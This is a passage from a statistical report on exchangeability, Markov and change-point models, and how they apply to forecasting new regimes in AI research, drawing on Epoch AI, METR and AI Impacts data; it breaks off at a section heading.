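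The standard model of this kind is a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. A state could be the kind drawn most recently, or the method that dominates the field in a given year. In *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, Diaconis and Freedman (1980) asked what someone must believe about a sequence to treat it as a Markov chain with unknown probabilities. Their condition, now often called *Markov exchangeability*, is that two sequences are equally probable if they begin in the same state and contain each transition the same number of times.

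Fortini, Ladelli and colleagues (2002), in *On mixtures of distributions of Markov chains*, give an example with two states:

- 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1
- 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1

Both sequences start at 0 and move from 0 to 0 twice, from 0 to 1 four times, from 1 to 0 three times and from 1 to 1 once. Markov exchangeability therefore gives them the same probability. It does so for all 40 sequences with this start and these counts, whereas full exchangeability would give the same probability to all 462 arrangements of six 0s and five 1s (own calculations).

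The theorem of Diaconis and Freedman concerns processes that are *recurrent*, meaning that they return to their starting state infinitely often. Such a process is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is Markov exchangeable. With n_ij for the number of moves from state i to state j, a sequence then has probability

$$\int \prod_{i,j} p_{ij}^{\,n_{ij}}\,d\mu(p),$$

where p is a table of transition probabilities and μ is the forecaster's prior over such tables.

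*Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2014) outlines the proof, which cuts the sequence each time it returns to its starting state. The first sequence above becomes 0 | 0 1 | 0 1 | 0 | 0 1 1 | 0 1. Swapping complete blocks doesn't change any transition count, so the blocks are exchangeable. If the process keeps returning to its starting state, there are infinitely many blocks, and de Finetti's original theorem applies to them.

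The theorem makes it easy to predict the next state. In the synthetic Markov tasks of *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026), each row of the table is independent, and every set of probabilities for a row is equally likely. We can then forecast by applying Laplace's rule separately to each state (own derivation). The example sequence ends in state 1. State 0 has followed state 1 three times out of four, so the chance that it comes next is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. Applying Laplace's rule to the whole sequence, ignoring order, would give 7/13, or 54%.

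If the process has never visited a state, the same rule gives each of that state's t possible successors a probability of 1/t. So if a new method comes to dominate AI research, the model's first forecast of what will follow it comes entirely from the prior, as with the empty group.

De Finetti's own version used a list of successors for each state. In the first sequence, the states that follow a 0 are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and those that follow a 1 are 0, 0, 1, 0. His condition is that the order within each list carries no information. Fortini and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to Markov exchangeability together with recurrence. They consider the condition reasonable when the previous outcome is relevant to the next, but the order in time is irrelevant once we group the observations by previous outcome.

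Recurrence is the condition that matters most for AI, and accounts differ on whether de Finetti saw the need for it. Halberstam and Hutchcroft (2024), in *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes*, attribute to him an incorrect version of the theorem without it, while Fortini and colleagues say his conjecture included it.

### A switch that happens only once

A process might start in state 0, move to state 1 at some point, and never go back. State 0 might be a world without artificial general intelligence, and state 1 a world with it. The two states might also be an industry before and after a technique becomes standard.

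A history with ten 0s followed by 1s contains nine moves from 0 to 0, and one with eleven 0s contains ten. No two possible histories have the same transition counts, because each switches at a different date. Markov exchangeability only requires histories with the same counts to be equally probable, so it holds here whatever probabilities the forecaster gives to the different dates (own derivation).

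She could, for example, be certain that the switch will come at the tenth transition. Her beliefs would be Markov exchangeable but not a mixture of Markov chains. A chain that leaves state 0 with probability h at each step switches at the tenth transition with probability (1 − h)⁹h. This is at most 3.9%, when h = 0.1, so no mixture of chains can give that date a higher probability (own calculation).

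Suppose nine transitions have passed without a switch. The table shows three forecasts for the tenth, all compatible with Markov exchangeability (own calculations).

| Belief about the date of the switch | Chance at the tenth transition |
|---|---|
| Certainly the tenth transition | 100% |
| A constant but unknown chance at each step, with all values equally likely | 1/11 ≈ 9% |
| Certainly the thousandth transition | 0% |

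Markov exchangeability places no limits on when an irreversible change will come, so it gives no reason to prefer the middle row, Laplace's rule, even though that looks like the sensible choice. The forecaster has to add the assumption that the chance of switching is constant, and she can't check this against a record that contains no switch.

We can see why from the work of Halberstam and Hutchcroft, who proved Diaconis and Freedman's conjecture about processes that visit each state only finitely often. If we fix the starting state and the number of times each transition will ever occur, at most one Markov-exchangeable process fits. Their classification also covers processes that, like our switch, pass through some states for a limited time and then stay among others permanently.

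A forecaster can estimate the transition probabilities of a recurrent process by counting transitions. If the process never returns, she is instead learning how many times each transition will ever happen. For the switch, this is just its date, which she will know only after it has happened (own interpretation).

The sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, … is another of their examples. It is Markov exchangeable but not a mixture of Markov chains, because a Markov chain's probability of leaving state 2 can't depend on whether it has already been there once. We could read the sequence as a history in which each method dominates for two periods before a new one replaces it. The novelty probability then alternates between 0 and 100%, whereas in a Markov chain with the same long-run counts it would be 50% every time (own calculation).

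Fortini and colleagues give an example in which the final departure from a state affects the order of its successor list. A process follows either 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 2, … or 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 2, …, each with probability 1/2. The two paths have the same transition counts, so the process is Markov exchangeable. But the successors of state 0, in order, are 1, 0, 2 on one path and 0, 1, 2 on the other. The irreversible move to 2 is always last, and a forecaster who treated the order as uninformative would wrongly give some probability to its coming earlier.

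A finite version of the theorem doesn't help with one-way changes either. Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, proved that a stretch of a finite Markov-exchangeable sequence is nearly a mixture of Markov chains if the sequence is stationary. Stationarity requires the chance of being in state 1 to be the same at every step, but in our process that chance rises at each step by the probability that the switch happens then. So if the process is stationary, the switch never happens within the sequence (own derivation).

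A forecaster could restore recurrence by describing AI research more coarsely. If she labeled each year by whether funding rose or fell, both labels would keep recurring, and the transition counts would give her a reasonable estimate of how likely a fall is after a rise. But she would get this recurrence by leaving out the names of the methods, so she couldn't use the counts to estimate the chance that a new method will appear.

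She could instead label each draw as "new kind" or "old kind" and treat the labels as a Markov chain, which would allow discoveries to cluster in a way that simple urn models do not. But the transition probabilities would stay constant, so the model could not represent a field where discovery is slowing down or speeding up.

### Estimating novelty in a Markov sequence

Where recurrence is plausible, the weaker symmetry supports estimates of what remains unseen. *Bayesian Nonparametric Analysis of Reversible Markov Chains* (Bacallado, Favaro and Trippa, 2013) develops such an estimate for computer simulations of proteins. A protein in water keeps changing shape, and each shape is a state. Scientists want to know how many new shapes will appear in the next m transitions to decide whether to continue an expensive simulation.

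Their model is a random walk between states, with an extra state we can call the hub. From its present state, the process either follows a connection it has used before or goes to the hub. From the hub, it moves to a known state or a new one. The process adds weight to the connections it uses, so it tends to use them again.

In this model, the chance that the next state is new depends on the present state. If a quarter of the weight at the present state leads to the hub, and a quarter of the weight at the hub leads to unseen states, that chance is 1/16. At a state with half its weight leading to the hub, it would be 1/8 (own example). A forecaster might likewise think that some lines of AI research lead to something new more often than others.

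Two of the model's three parameters, θ and α, play much the same role as in Pitman's rule. The third, β, runs from 0 to 1 and controls how much the present state matters. When β is 1, the present state has no influence and the process becomes the exchangeable two-parameter urn. The forecaster can therefore treat exchangeability as one end of a scale instead of accepting or rejecting it outright.

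But Bacallado and colleagues prove that their process returns infinitely often to every state it has visited. It is also a mixture of *reversible* chains, which means that once a chain has settled down, any sequence of states is as probable as the same sequence in reverse. These properties suit a protein, whose movements often follow reversible physical laws, but they don't suit AI research. Recurrent networks would have to return to dominance again and again, and moves from the Transformer back to its predecessors would have to be as common as moves forward.

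Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) don't require reversibility in *Just Wing It*. They observe that the Good–Turing estimate can fail badly when neighbouring draws resemble each other, as in a "sticky" chain, which usually repeats its present kind and occasionally jumps to a kind chosen from the long-run distribution.

Suppose there are a million equally common kinds, and the chain jumps with probability 0.1 at each step. In 1,000 draws it visits about 100 kinds, so unseen kinds make up 99.99% of the long-run distribution. A kind appears exactly once only if the chain jumps to it and immediately jumps away. This happens at about 1% of the draws, so the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen kinds' share is about 1% (own calculations).

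Pananjady and colleagues' solution, the windowed Good–Turing estimator, ignores matches between neighbouring draws, which reflect stickiness, and counts the share of draws that have no match further away in the sequence. They found that it can do much better than the original Good–Turing estimator in tests on simulated chains and on sequences made from ordinary text.

They also prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of possible kinds. It depends on the *mixing time* T, the number of steps after which the chain's starting state has little effect on the probabilities for its current state. More precisely, these probabilities must be within a total variation distance of 1/4 of the long-run ones, whatever the starting state. With n draws, the mean squared error is of order T/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no estimator can do much better.

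However, the estimator estimates the chance that a fresh, independent draw from the long-run distribution would be new, whereas this report's novelty probability is the chance that the next draw is new. In the sticky example, the first is 99.99% but the second is only about 10%, because the chain first has to jump (own calculation). The same gap could arise in AI if laboratories mostly release variants of their latest system. A forecaster might then correctly conclude that most possible kinds of system are still unseen, yet expect the next release to be familiar.

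The guarantee also requires a stationary chain that can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a field that abandons its old methods for good.

Even if AI research eventually returned to its old states, the record would probably be too short. Suppose the mixing time T, after which the field's state depends little on where it started, is ten years, and the record length n is seventy. T/n is then 1/7, which corresponds to a typical error of about 38 percentage points before including the constants and the logarithmic factor (own calculation). Counting papers instead of years would not help, because at a thousand papers a year, both T and n would be a thousand times larger.

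## Can changes of regime be treated as draws in their own right?

A field that abandons its old methods for good has no long-run distribution for a forecaster to learn. It may still go through periods of little change, which a *change-point model* treats as regimes, each with its own fixed probabilities. Before every draw, there is a chance h that the current regime ends and another begins. Draws within a regime are exchangeable. The forecaster doesn't need to know where regimes begin and end, though she would if she grouped papers by year. The model also gives her a probability that the next draw will come from a new regime.

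### Averaging over possible histories

The forecaster doesn't know when past regimes ended, so she has to consider many possible histories. *Product Partition Models for Change Point Problems* (Barry and Hartigan, 1992) does this by cutting the record into consecutive blocks in every possible way. Each set of cuts has an initial weight, which is a product of one factor per block. If the chance of a change is always h, this weight includes a factor of h for each cut and 1 − h for each step without a cut. The forecaster multiplies the weight by the probability of the data in each block, treating the block as a separate exchangeable record. She then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the forecasts made under each set of cuts.

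Suppose that the first two of four papers use a certain method and the last two don't. Suppose also that the chance h of a regime change between consecutive papers is 0.1, and that within each regime every value for the share of papers using the method is equally likely beforehand. A change can occur at any of three points, so there are eight possible histories. The history with no change has weight 0.9³ × 1/30 = 0.0243, and the one with a single change in the middle has weight 0.9² × 0.1 × 1/9 = 0.0090. All eight weights add up to 0.0420, so the probability of no change is 58%, and the probability of a single change in the middle is 21% (own calculations).

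A record of 100 draws has about 6 × 10²⁹ possible histories, far too many to list. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid this by tracking only the run length, the number of draws since the last change. Histories with the same run length give the same forecast, so the forecaster can merge them. For each new draw, she does the following:

1. For every possible run length, work out how probable the new draw was, using only the earlier draws in that run.
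2. Multiply the weight of each run length by this probability.
3. Pass a share 1 − h of the result to a run one draw longer, and the remaining share h to a run of length zero, which means that the next draw opens a new regime.
4. Rescale the weights to add up to 1.

For the four papers, this reduces eight histories to four possible starting points for the latest regime (own calculations).

| Latest regime began with | Probability | Chance that the fifth paper uses the method, if the regime continues |
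|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 58% | 50% |
| Paper 2 | 8% | 40% |
| Paper 3 | 23% | 25% |
| Paper 4 | 11% | 33% |

The weighted average is 41.6%. A 10% chance that the fifth paper opens a new regime, where the method's chance is 50%, raises the forecast to 42.4%. Laplace's rule applied to the whole record would give 50%.

As with a group that has no draws yet, the 50% for the new regime comes entirely from the prior. Adams and MacKay assume that the parameters of successive regimes are independent draws from one distribution, which the forecaster has to supply. One of their tests uses British coal-mining explosions between 1851 and 1962 that killed at least ten men. The distribution in this test has a mean of one explosion a week, or about 5,800 over the whole period (own calculation), which is far more than occurred. The choice did little harm because each regime lasted long enough for the data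 to correct it, but as a forecast for the first week of a new regime it would have been much too high.

Barry and Hartigan show that, with suitable priors, enough observations can approximately determine the true blocks. This result concerns changes that have already happened. The chance of the next change depends on h, which Adams and MacKay fixed in advance in all three of their tests. In the coal-mining test, they assumed that a regime lasts 1,000 weeks on average. *A Gibbs sampling scheme to the product partition model* instead puts a prior on h and estimates it from two series from the Brazilian stock market.

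### Adding a possible new regime to a novelty estimate

Let q be the chance that the first draw of a new regime shows a kind that has never appeared in any regime. If the one-parameter rule holds within the current regime, and the forecaster is sure that all N draws belong to it, the novelty probability is

$$(1-h)\,\frac{\theta}{N+\theta}+h\,q.$$

With θ = 2 and N = 98, the estimate within the regime is 2/100, or 2%. If h is 0.05 and q is 0.6, the total is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.049, or 4.9%. Allowing for a new regime more than doubles the estimate, and about 60% of the total comes from the product of h and q, neither of which appears in the current regime's record of kinds (own calculations).

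The table shows how the total changes with the two numbers (own calculations).

| | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.01 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| h = 0.05 | 3.4% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| h = 0.10 | 4.8% | 7.8% | 10.8% |

More data from the current regime would help very little. If the record grew without limit and the regime never changed, the first term would shrink to zero, but the total could never fall below hq, which is 3% in the example. The problem is worse for longer forecasts. The chance of at least one change in the next 20 draws is 64%, so most of a forecast at that range concerns regimes with no data (own calculations).

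The value of q can be less than 1, because a new regime can start with a kind that an earlier one already produced. Neural networks, for example, were an old idea when they took over language processing. The first ball from a fresh urn always has a colour new to that urn, but the same colour may have been drawn from an earlier urn. To estimate q, the forecaster needs to know how much successive regimes have in common, which means looking at several of them.

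### Three changes in seventy years

If each draw is a year of AI research, the forecaster can try to estimate h from history. Suppose a historian counts three changes of regime in 70 years. Laplace's rule gives a chance of (3 + 1)/(70 + 2), or 5.6%, that another will occur in the next year. The 95% interval for h runs from 1.6% to 11.9%. In the novelty example, varying only h over this range, with q still at 0.6, gives totals from 2.9% to 8.9% (own calculations).

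The prior matters too. The table compares the uniform prior with two others of the same form as Davidson's rules with one virtual success (own calculations).

| Prior for h | Estimate of h | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5.6% | 1.6% to 11.9% |
| Mean of 10% a year | 5.0% | 1.4% to 10.7% |
| Mean of 1% a year | 2.4% | 0.6% to 5.1% |

Historians may also disagree about what counts as a change. With the uniform prior, a historian who counted only the rise of deep learning would estimate a 2.8% chance, and one who counted six changes would estimate 9.7% (own calculations).

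The calculation uses only the number of changes, so it still treats the years as exchangeable. Three changes spread evenly over the 70 years give the same h as three in the last 20, although in the second history changes seem to be becoming more frequent. If the years were exchangeable, all three changes would fall in the last 20 years only about 2% of the time. A forecaster who used just those 20 years would put h at 4/22, or 18% (own calculations).

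She could let h change from time to time, but then she would need to estimate how often it changes, and she has even fewer examples of that. However many levels she adds, she must either assume at the top level that order carries no information or choose a number herself. Adams and MacKay's general formula also lets h depend on the age of the regime, so that an old regime could be more likely to end than a young one. To fit it, she would need the lengths of many completed regimes, and she has at most three because she has only three changes.

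She can estimate q in the same way. If two of the three changes opened with a new kind, Laplace's rule gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), which is the 0.6 in the example, with a 95% interval from 19% to 93% (own calculations). The estimate is also circular, because historians often recognise a new regime by something new that appeared at its start. If they overlook regimes that began without anything new, the estimate of q will be too high.

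We can treat the regimes as draws and apply the Good–Turing estimate to them. Three changes make four regimes, and if each is of a different kind, the estimate is 4/4, which would mean that the next regime is certain to be of a new kind. But Robbins's bound for four draws allows a typical error of 50 percentage points (own calculation). The method is as valid for regimes as for moths, provided that the regimes are exchangeable, but four draws are too few for the estimate to be useful.

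### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson tried to forecast the world economy's next regime from about this many examples. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world product over two million years. He found that three modes of steady exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry) describe the series well. Each mode increased world product by a factor of a few hundred, and each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

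At 4% growth a year, the economy doubles in about 18 years. If the pattern continues, a mode a hundred times faster would double it in about 65 days. A mode in which the economy grows by a factor of 300 at 4% a year lasts about 145 years, so a successor is plausible fairly soon (own calculations). Hanson concludes that the data "weakly" suggest that a mode with a doubling time of days might appear within the next century.

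The word "weakly" is apt, because three modes provide only two speed-ups. Suppose these were factors of 100 and 200, which would be a close match. If speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% prediction interval for the next one runs from about 0.07 to about 290,000 (own calculation), so the next mode could be much slower than industry. A narrower forecast requires assuming that the factor is nearly constant, and two observations can't show that it is.

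Even the number of modes depends on the formula. Hanson found three when he let modes replace or support one another, but a simple sum of exponentials needed four to fit the same series. His fit also suggests that industry complemented farming, so the industrial revolution was a smoother transition than a sudden change of regime.

Growth may have accelerated continuously rather than in distinct modes. *Cold Takes' A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could also explain why growth is so much faster now. It calls Hanson's paper the main attempt its author knows of to explore the question. The early data are too poor to settle this. Hanson started from a series by the economist Brad De Long and adjusted it to fit newer estimates of prehistoric population, so the oldest part of the curve depends on guesses about how many people were alive.

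Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues more modestly that even someone who distrusts all detailed explanations of past growth should give some probability to growth speeding up considerably again, because it has done so before. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how much probability to give.

### Discontinuities in technology

Because any one history contains so few changes of regime, a forecaster might look at many histories instead. The research group AI Impacts searched for cases in which a technology suddenly advanced far beyond its previous trend. It measures these discontinuities in years of progress at the previous rate, and classes those of at least 100 years as *large* and those of 10 to 100 years as *moderate*. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that, across 37 trends, ten events produced large discontinuities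 and also clearly broke with the past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* uses a slightly different count that doesn't require a clear break, and lists large discontinuities in 15 of 38 trends.

AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain a discontinuity, so these fractions don't give the frequency of discontinuities in technology generally. It had collected about ninety suggestions, many of them from personal contacts and from questions it posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). AI Impacts (2015) describes the result as a loose upper bound on the frequency of discontinuities in similar trends.

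A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, classified 12 of 50 technologies as having a "big" discontinuity. In the discussion, readers questioned where it drew the line between big and medium discontinuities. Its author suggested that perhaps a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the share from 24% to 8% (own calculation).

Converting a share of trends into a yearly chance also requires knowing how long the records are. If 32% of trends have a large discontinuity at some point, the yearly chance per trend is about 0.4% for records that last a century and 0.04% for records that last a millennium (own calculation).

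The definition has a more basic problem for AI, because the faster a field moves, the harder it is for any development in it to count. A trend that doubles once a century needs only a sudden doubling to qualify as a large discontinuity, whereas one that doubles every two years needs a sudden increase by a factor of 2⁵⁰, about a million billion (own calculation). AI could therefore go through a major change of regime without adding a case to AI Impacts' list.

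### A break in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests whether the best score began rising at a different rate, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. It fits two straight lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The errors are smallest with a break on 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year afterward, so the rate increased by about 90%.

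With only seventeen data points, the estimates are uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break, and from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3.1 for the speed-up. The evidence multiplies the odds of a break by 5.7 (the Bayes factor). That would raise an initial probability of 50% to 85%, and one of 20% to 59% (own calculations).

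The comparison was also with only a single straight line. A curve that bends gradually might fit as well or better, but Epoch AI left testing this for later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, including steadily accelerating ones. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions for the next six months, and repeated this as the data grew.

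Three of four measures had accelerated: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics results. For all three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the data don't establish that there was a sudden break.

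The fourth measure, based on a set of programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could easily have gone undetected. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that AI as a whole went through a single regime change.

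The timing of the speed-up only roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that METR's faster trend seems to begin around February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and that several earlier models also fall on the faster trend. In Epoch AI's separate fit to METR's data, the break comes in October 2024 and the speed-up is only 40%.

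The break also depends on the index's scale. *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of a point on the index, much as they do for IQ. If we stretched all the differences below the April 2024 record by a factor of 1.85, the two lines would become one, and every model would keep its place in the ranking (own derivation). A novelty estimate avoids this problem because it depends only on which kinds have appeared, but for the same reason it can't use the break in the index as evidence about new kinds.

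The change in 2024 was very small by AI Impacts' standards. On Epoch AI's trend lines, the first reasoning models in September 2024 were about 4.7 points above the line for other models, or roughly nine months of progress. At the older models' rate of progress, a moderate discontinuity would have required a jump of at least 64 points (own calculations).

### One steady trend or a series of shifts

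Progress on the index has been steady since 2024. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced in a straight line at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, close to the 15 points in the earlier analysis. Other models had advanced at 6 points a year. Someone who regards recent progress as a single regime can cite this trend as evidence, since it stayed straight while laboratories repeatedly replaced their best systems.

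But the two lines overlap. Epoch AI follows the older type of model until February 2025, five months after the first reasoning models appeared. So what looks like a change point in the record scores may be the moment when a new group of models overtook an old one, with neither group changing its pace. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes the same effect in company revenues. OpenAI's revenue grew 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, and as Anthropic's share of the total increased, total growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised 8-fold in 2026. A forecaster who saw only the total might look for a change of regime in 2025, even though the faster process had started earlier and had been too small to notice.

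This possibility is hopeful because it would let a forecaster see a regime coming. But she would have to pick out the right small process from the many that never grow large, and she could identify it from the revenue figures only in retrospect.

There may already have been another break. In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration.

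Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's overall range for the speed-up is wider, from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about the cause, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

The evidence for a change in rate depends heavily on three models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump, at the model called Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Anthropic was also catching up, which complicates the public scores. Its best public model was about 3 points behind the leader in November 2025 and held the record by June 2026.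 Between those dates Anthropic's best score rose at 23 points a year, while the overall record rose at only 17 (own calculations from Epoch AI's data). One laboratory can therefore enter a faster regime while the frontier as a whole barely departs from its trend.

The evidence for at least one speed-up in mathematics and programming since 2023 is good, and METR's findings make a second one likely at Anthropic. The frequency of such changes is much harder to estimate. One break in the four years of Epoch AI's first analysis gives a yearly chance of (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 33%, by the rule that gave 5.6% for the historian's three changes (own calculation). The two figures differ because a steeper trend is a far smaller event than the replacement of one research tradition by another. Such a replacement can also happen without a visible break in the trend, since the index measures only how well models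 perform, not the methods behind them.

A forecaster who counts small changes as regimes should therefore lower q, because a small change is less likely to bring a new kind. If h is 33% and q is 10%, the contribution to the novelty probability is 3.3%, about the same as when h is 5.6% and q is 60% (own calculation). Her estimate is sound only if both numbers refer to the same sort of change. If she took h from Epoch AI's chart and q from a history of research traditions, she would multiply 33% by 60% and get about 20%, which is six times too high.

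## Could a failure of exchangeability be noticed in time?

A forecaster who allows for a new regime has to set its probability largely by judgement. To avoid this, she might prefer to keep the simpler exchangeable model and drop it as soon as she can tell from the record that it no longer works. Whether this plan is safe depends on how quickly she could tell, and on what it means for exchangeability to fail, which philosophers of probability disagree about.

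### Opinions and processes

De Finetti treated exchangeability as a description of the predictor's opinions, which he measured by bets. *The subjective theory* (Gillies, 2000) describes a scheme in which a person names a price for a ticket that pays out if some event happens, without knowing whether he will have to buy or sell it. His prices must be coherent, which means that no combination of bets can guarantee him a loss. Someone who considers draws exchangeable sets the same price for a ticket on red, red, blue as for one on blue, red, red. Those prices remain coherent whatever colours come up, so no fact can refute them.

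Someone who bets at coherent prices can still lose money. De Finetti used to have his students bet on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The students broke no rule of probability, but the porter nearly always did best because he knew more about football than anyone else.

Objectivists think some probabilities are facts about the world. The chance that an atom of a uranium isotope decays within a year seems as objective as the atom's mass. On this view, exchangeability is a claim about the process that produces the draws, and it can be false even if nobody suspects it. Frank Ramsey, who developed the subjective theory independently of de Finetti, also accepted objective probabilities. According to the summary *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 4* (2014), de Finetti considered objective probabilities an illusion, while Gillies concluded that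 they exist.

### The game of red or blue

Gillies's objection to de Finetti uses a game that goes back to the mathematician William Feller and the philosopher Karl Popper. A score starts at zero. In each round someone tosses a fair coin, adds a point for heads and subtracts one for tails. The round is blue if the new score is zero or more, and red if it is negative. The observer sees only the colours and doesn't know how they arise.

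The colours come in long runs because the score has to return to zero before the colour can change. In 1,000 rounds the colour changes about 25 times on average, compared with about 500 if each round were an independent toss between red and blue (own calculations). Anyone who looks at the record can see that the order matters.

An observer with an exchangeable prior cannot use this. Suppose she applies Laplace's rule after 900 blue rounds followed by 100 red ones, and the score is now −20. The next 19 rounds must be red, however the coin lands. She puts the chance of blue in the next round at 901/1,002, or 90%. After watching all 19 red rounds, she still puts it at 88% (own calculations).

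More data will not correct someone who wrongly assumes exchangeability. If she considers every ordering of the whole sequence equally probable, then after seeing the first N draws she must also consider every ordering of the remaining draws equally probable (own derivation). She started out certain that order carries no information, and conditioning on evidence cannot make her less certain of that.

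*Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) gives a small example of what such a person can learn. She thinks it equally likely that a coin lands heads 75% of the time or 25% of the time. After h heads in n tosses, the odds in favour of 75% are 3 to the power 2h − n, so only the number of heads affects her opinion. If twenty tosses alternate between heads and tails, the odds are still even, and she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at one half (own calculation).

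Most people would expect heads. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz uses the same alternating record to argue that a rational person's opinions should not be exchangeable in the first place.

An objectivist can treat independence as a hypothesis, test it against the record and replace it when it fails, but a person whose whole prior is exchangeable has no other hypothesis to replace it with.

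### A wider prior, and what it costs

A subjectivist can reply that the observer chose a bad prior, since few sensible people are certain that order doesn't matter. Schwarz thinks a rational person would divide her belief between stable chance processes, fixed patterns and Markov processes. This mixture would not be exchangeable or satisfy any of the weaker symmetries. He tentatively suggests that de Finetti's theorem could still describe the part of her belief that remains once she sets the fixed patterns aside.

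Even a small prior probability on the right pattern is enough for her to notice it. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/1,000 to strict alternation starting with heads, and the rest to an exchangeable prior that treats all frequencies of heads as equally likely. The twenty alternating tosses have a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million under the exchangeable prior and 1 under strict alternation. After seeing them, she raises her probability of strict alternation to 99.97% (own calculation).

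But she needs to have thought of alternation before the tosses began. Zabell's problem of the missing list also arises here, with patterns in time instead of kinds. Kingman's theorem lets a forecaster reason about kinds she has never imagined, but it doesn't help with unimagined ways that order could matter. She can put some weight on faster discovery and some on the abandonment of old methods, but if AI research departs from exchangeability in a way that is not on her list, her wider prior is no better than the narrow one.

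In practice, a subjectivist would probably keep an exchangeable prior while it predicted well and rethink it if it began to predict badly, much as an objectivist would. This is reasonable, but the rule for updating a prior doesn't specify when to rethink it. One need not side fully with either camp. Dawid's *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* draws on both de Finetti and Popper to explain what probability models imply about the world. Both camps can also use the same tests. If someone who pays attention to the order of outcomes could steadily win money betting at a subjectivist's prices, an objectivist will say that exchangeability is false, and the subjectivist will say that she should have priced the bets differently.

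### Seventeen changes of lead

The simplest test uses only the ranking of scores. If scores are exchangeable, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a record. We have already applied this test to METR's time horizons. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports a count by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI in which the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks.

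The number of changes to expect depends on how many models Epoch AI scored between then and June 2026. Its table includes at least 60 scored models from November 2024 to June 2026. The news site ProPakistani reported that the index ranked 198 models in all, including those from before 2024, so the right number is between 60 and 198. The table below shows what exchangeability would predict (own calculations).

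| Models | Expected changes of lead | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 198 | 4.9 | 2.1 |

Even with 198 models, the chance of 17 or more changes under exchangeability is about 1 in 400,000 (own calculation). Starting the series in 2024 also favours exchangeability, because including earlier models would make later records rarer.

Some changes of lead are too small to trust. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.00, with intervals more than ten points wide, while ProPakistani's report put Claude Fable 5 ahead, 161 to 160. But even if 8 of the 17 changes were errors of this sort, the other 9 would still be two standard deviations above the number expected for 198 models.

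Models have also lost the lead sooner than exchangeability would predict. If scores were exchangeable, the best of the first n would have an even chance of still being the best after 2n (own derivation), so a model that led after 100 releases would have an even chance of still leading after 200. Instead, GPT-4 led for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months.

As with the time horizons, this rules out exchangeability for the scores but not for the kinds of system. A new kind might appear with a low score and never take the lead, so the record test would miss it.

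### Betting against exchangeability

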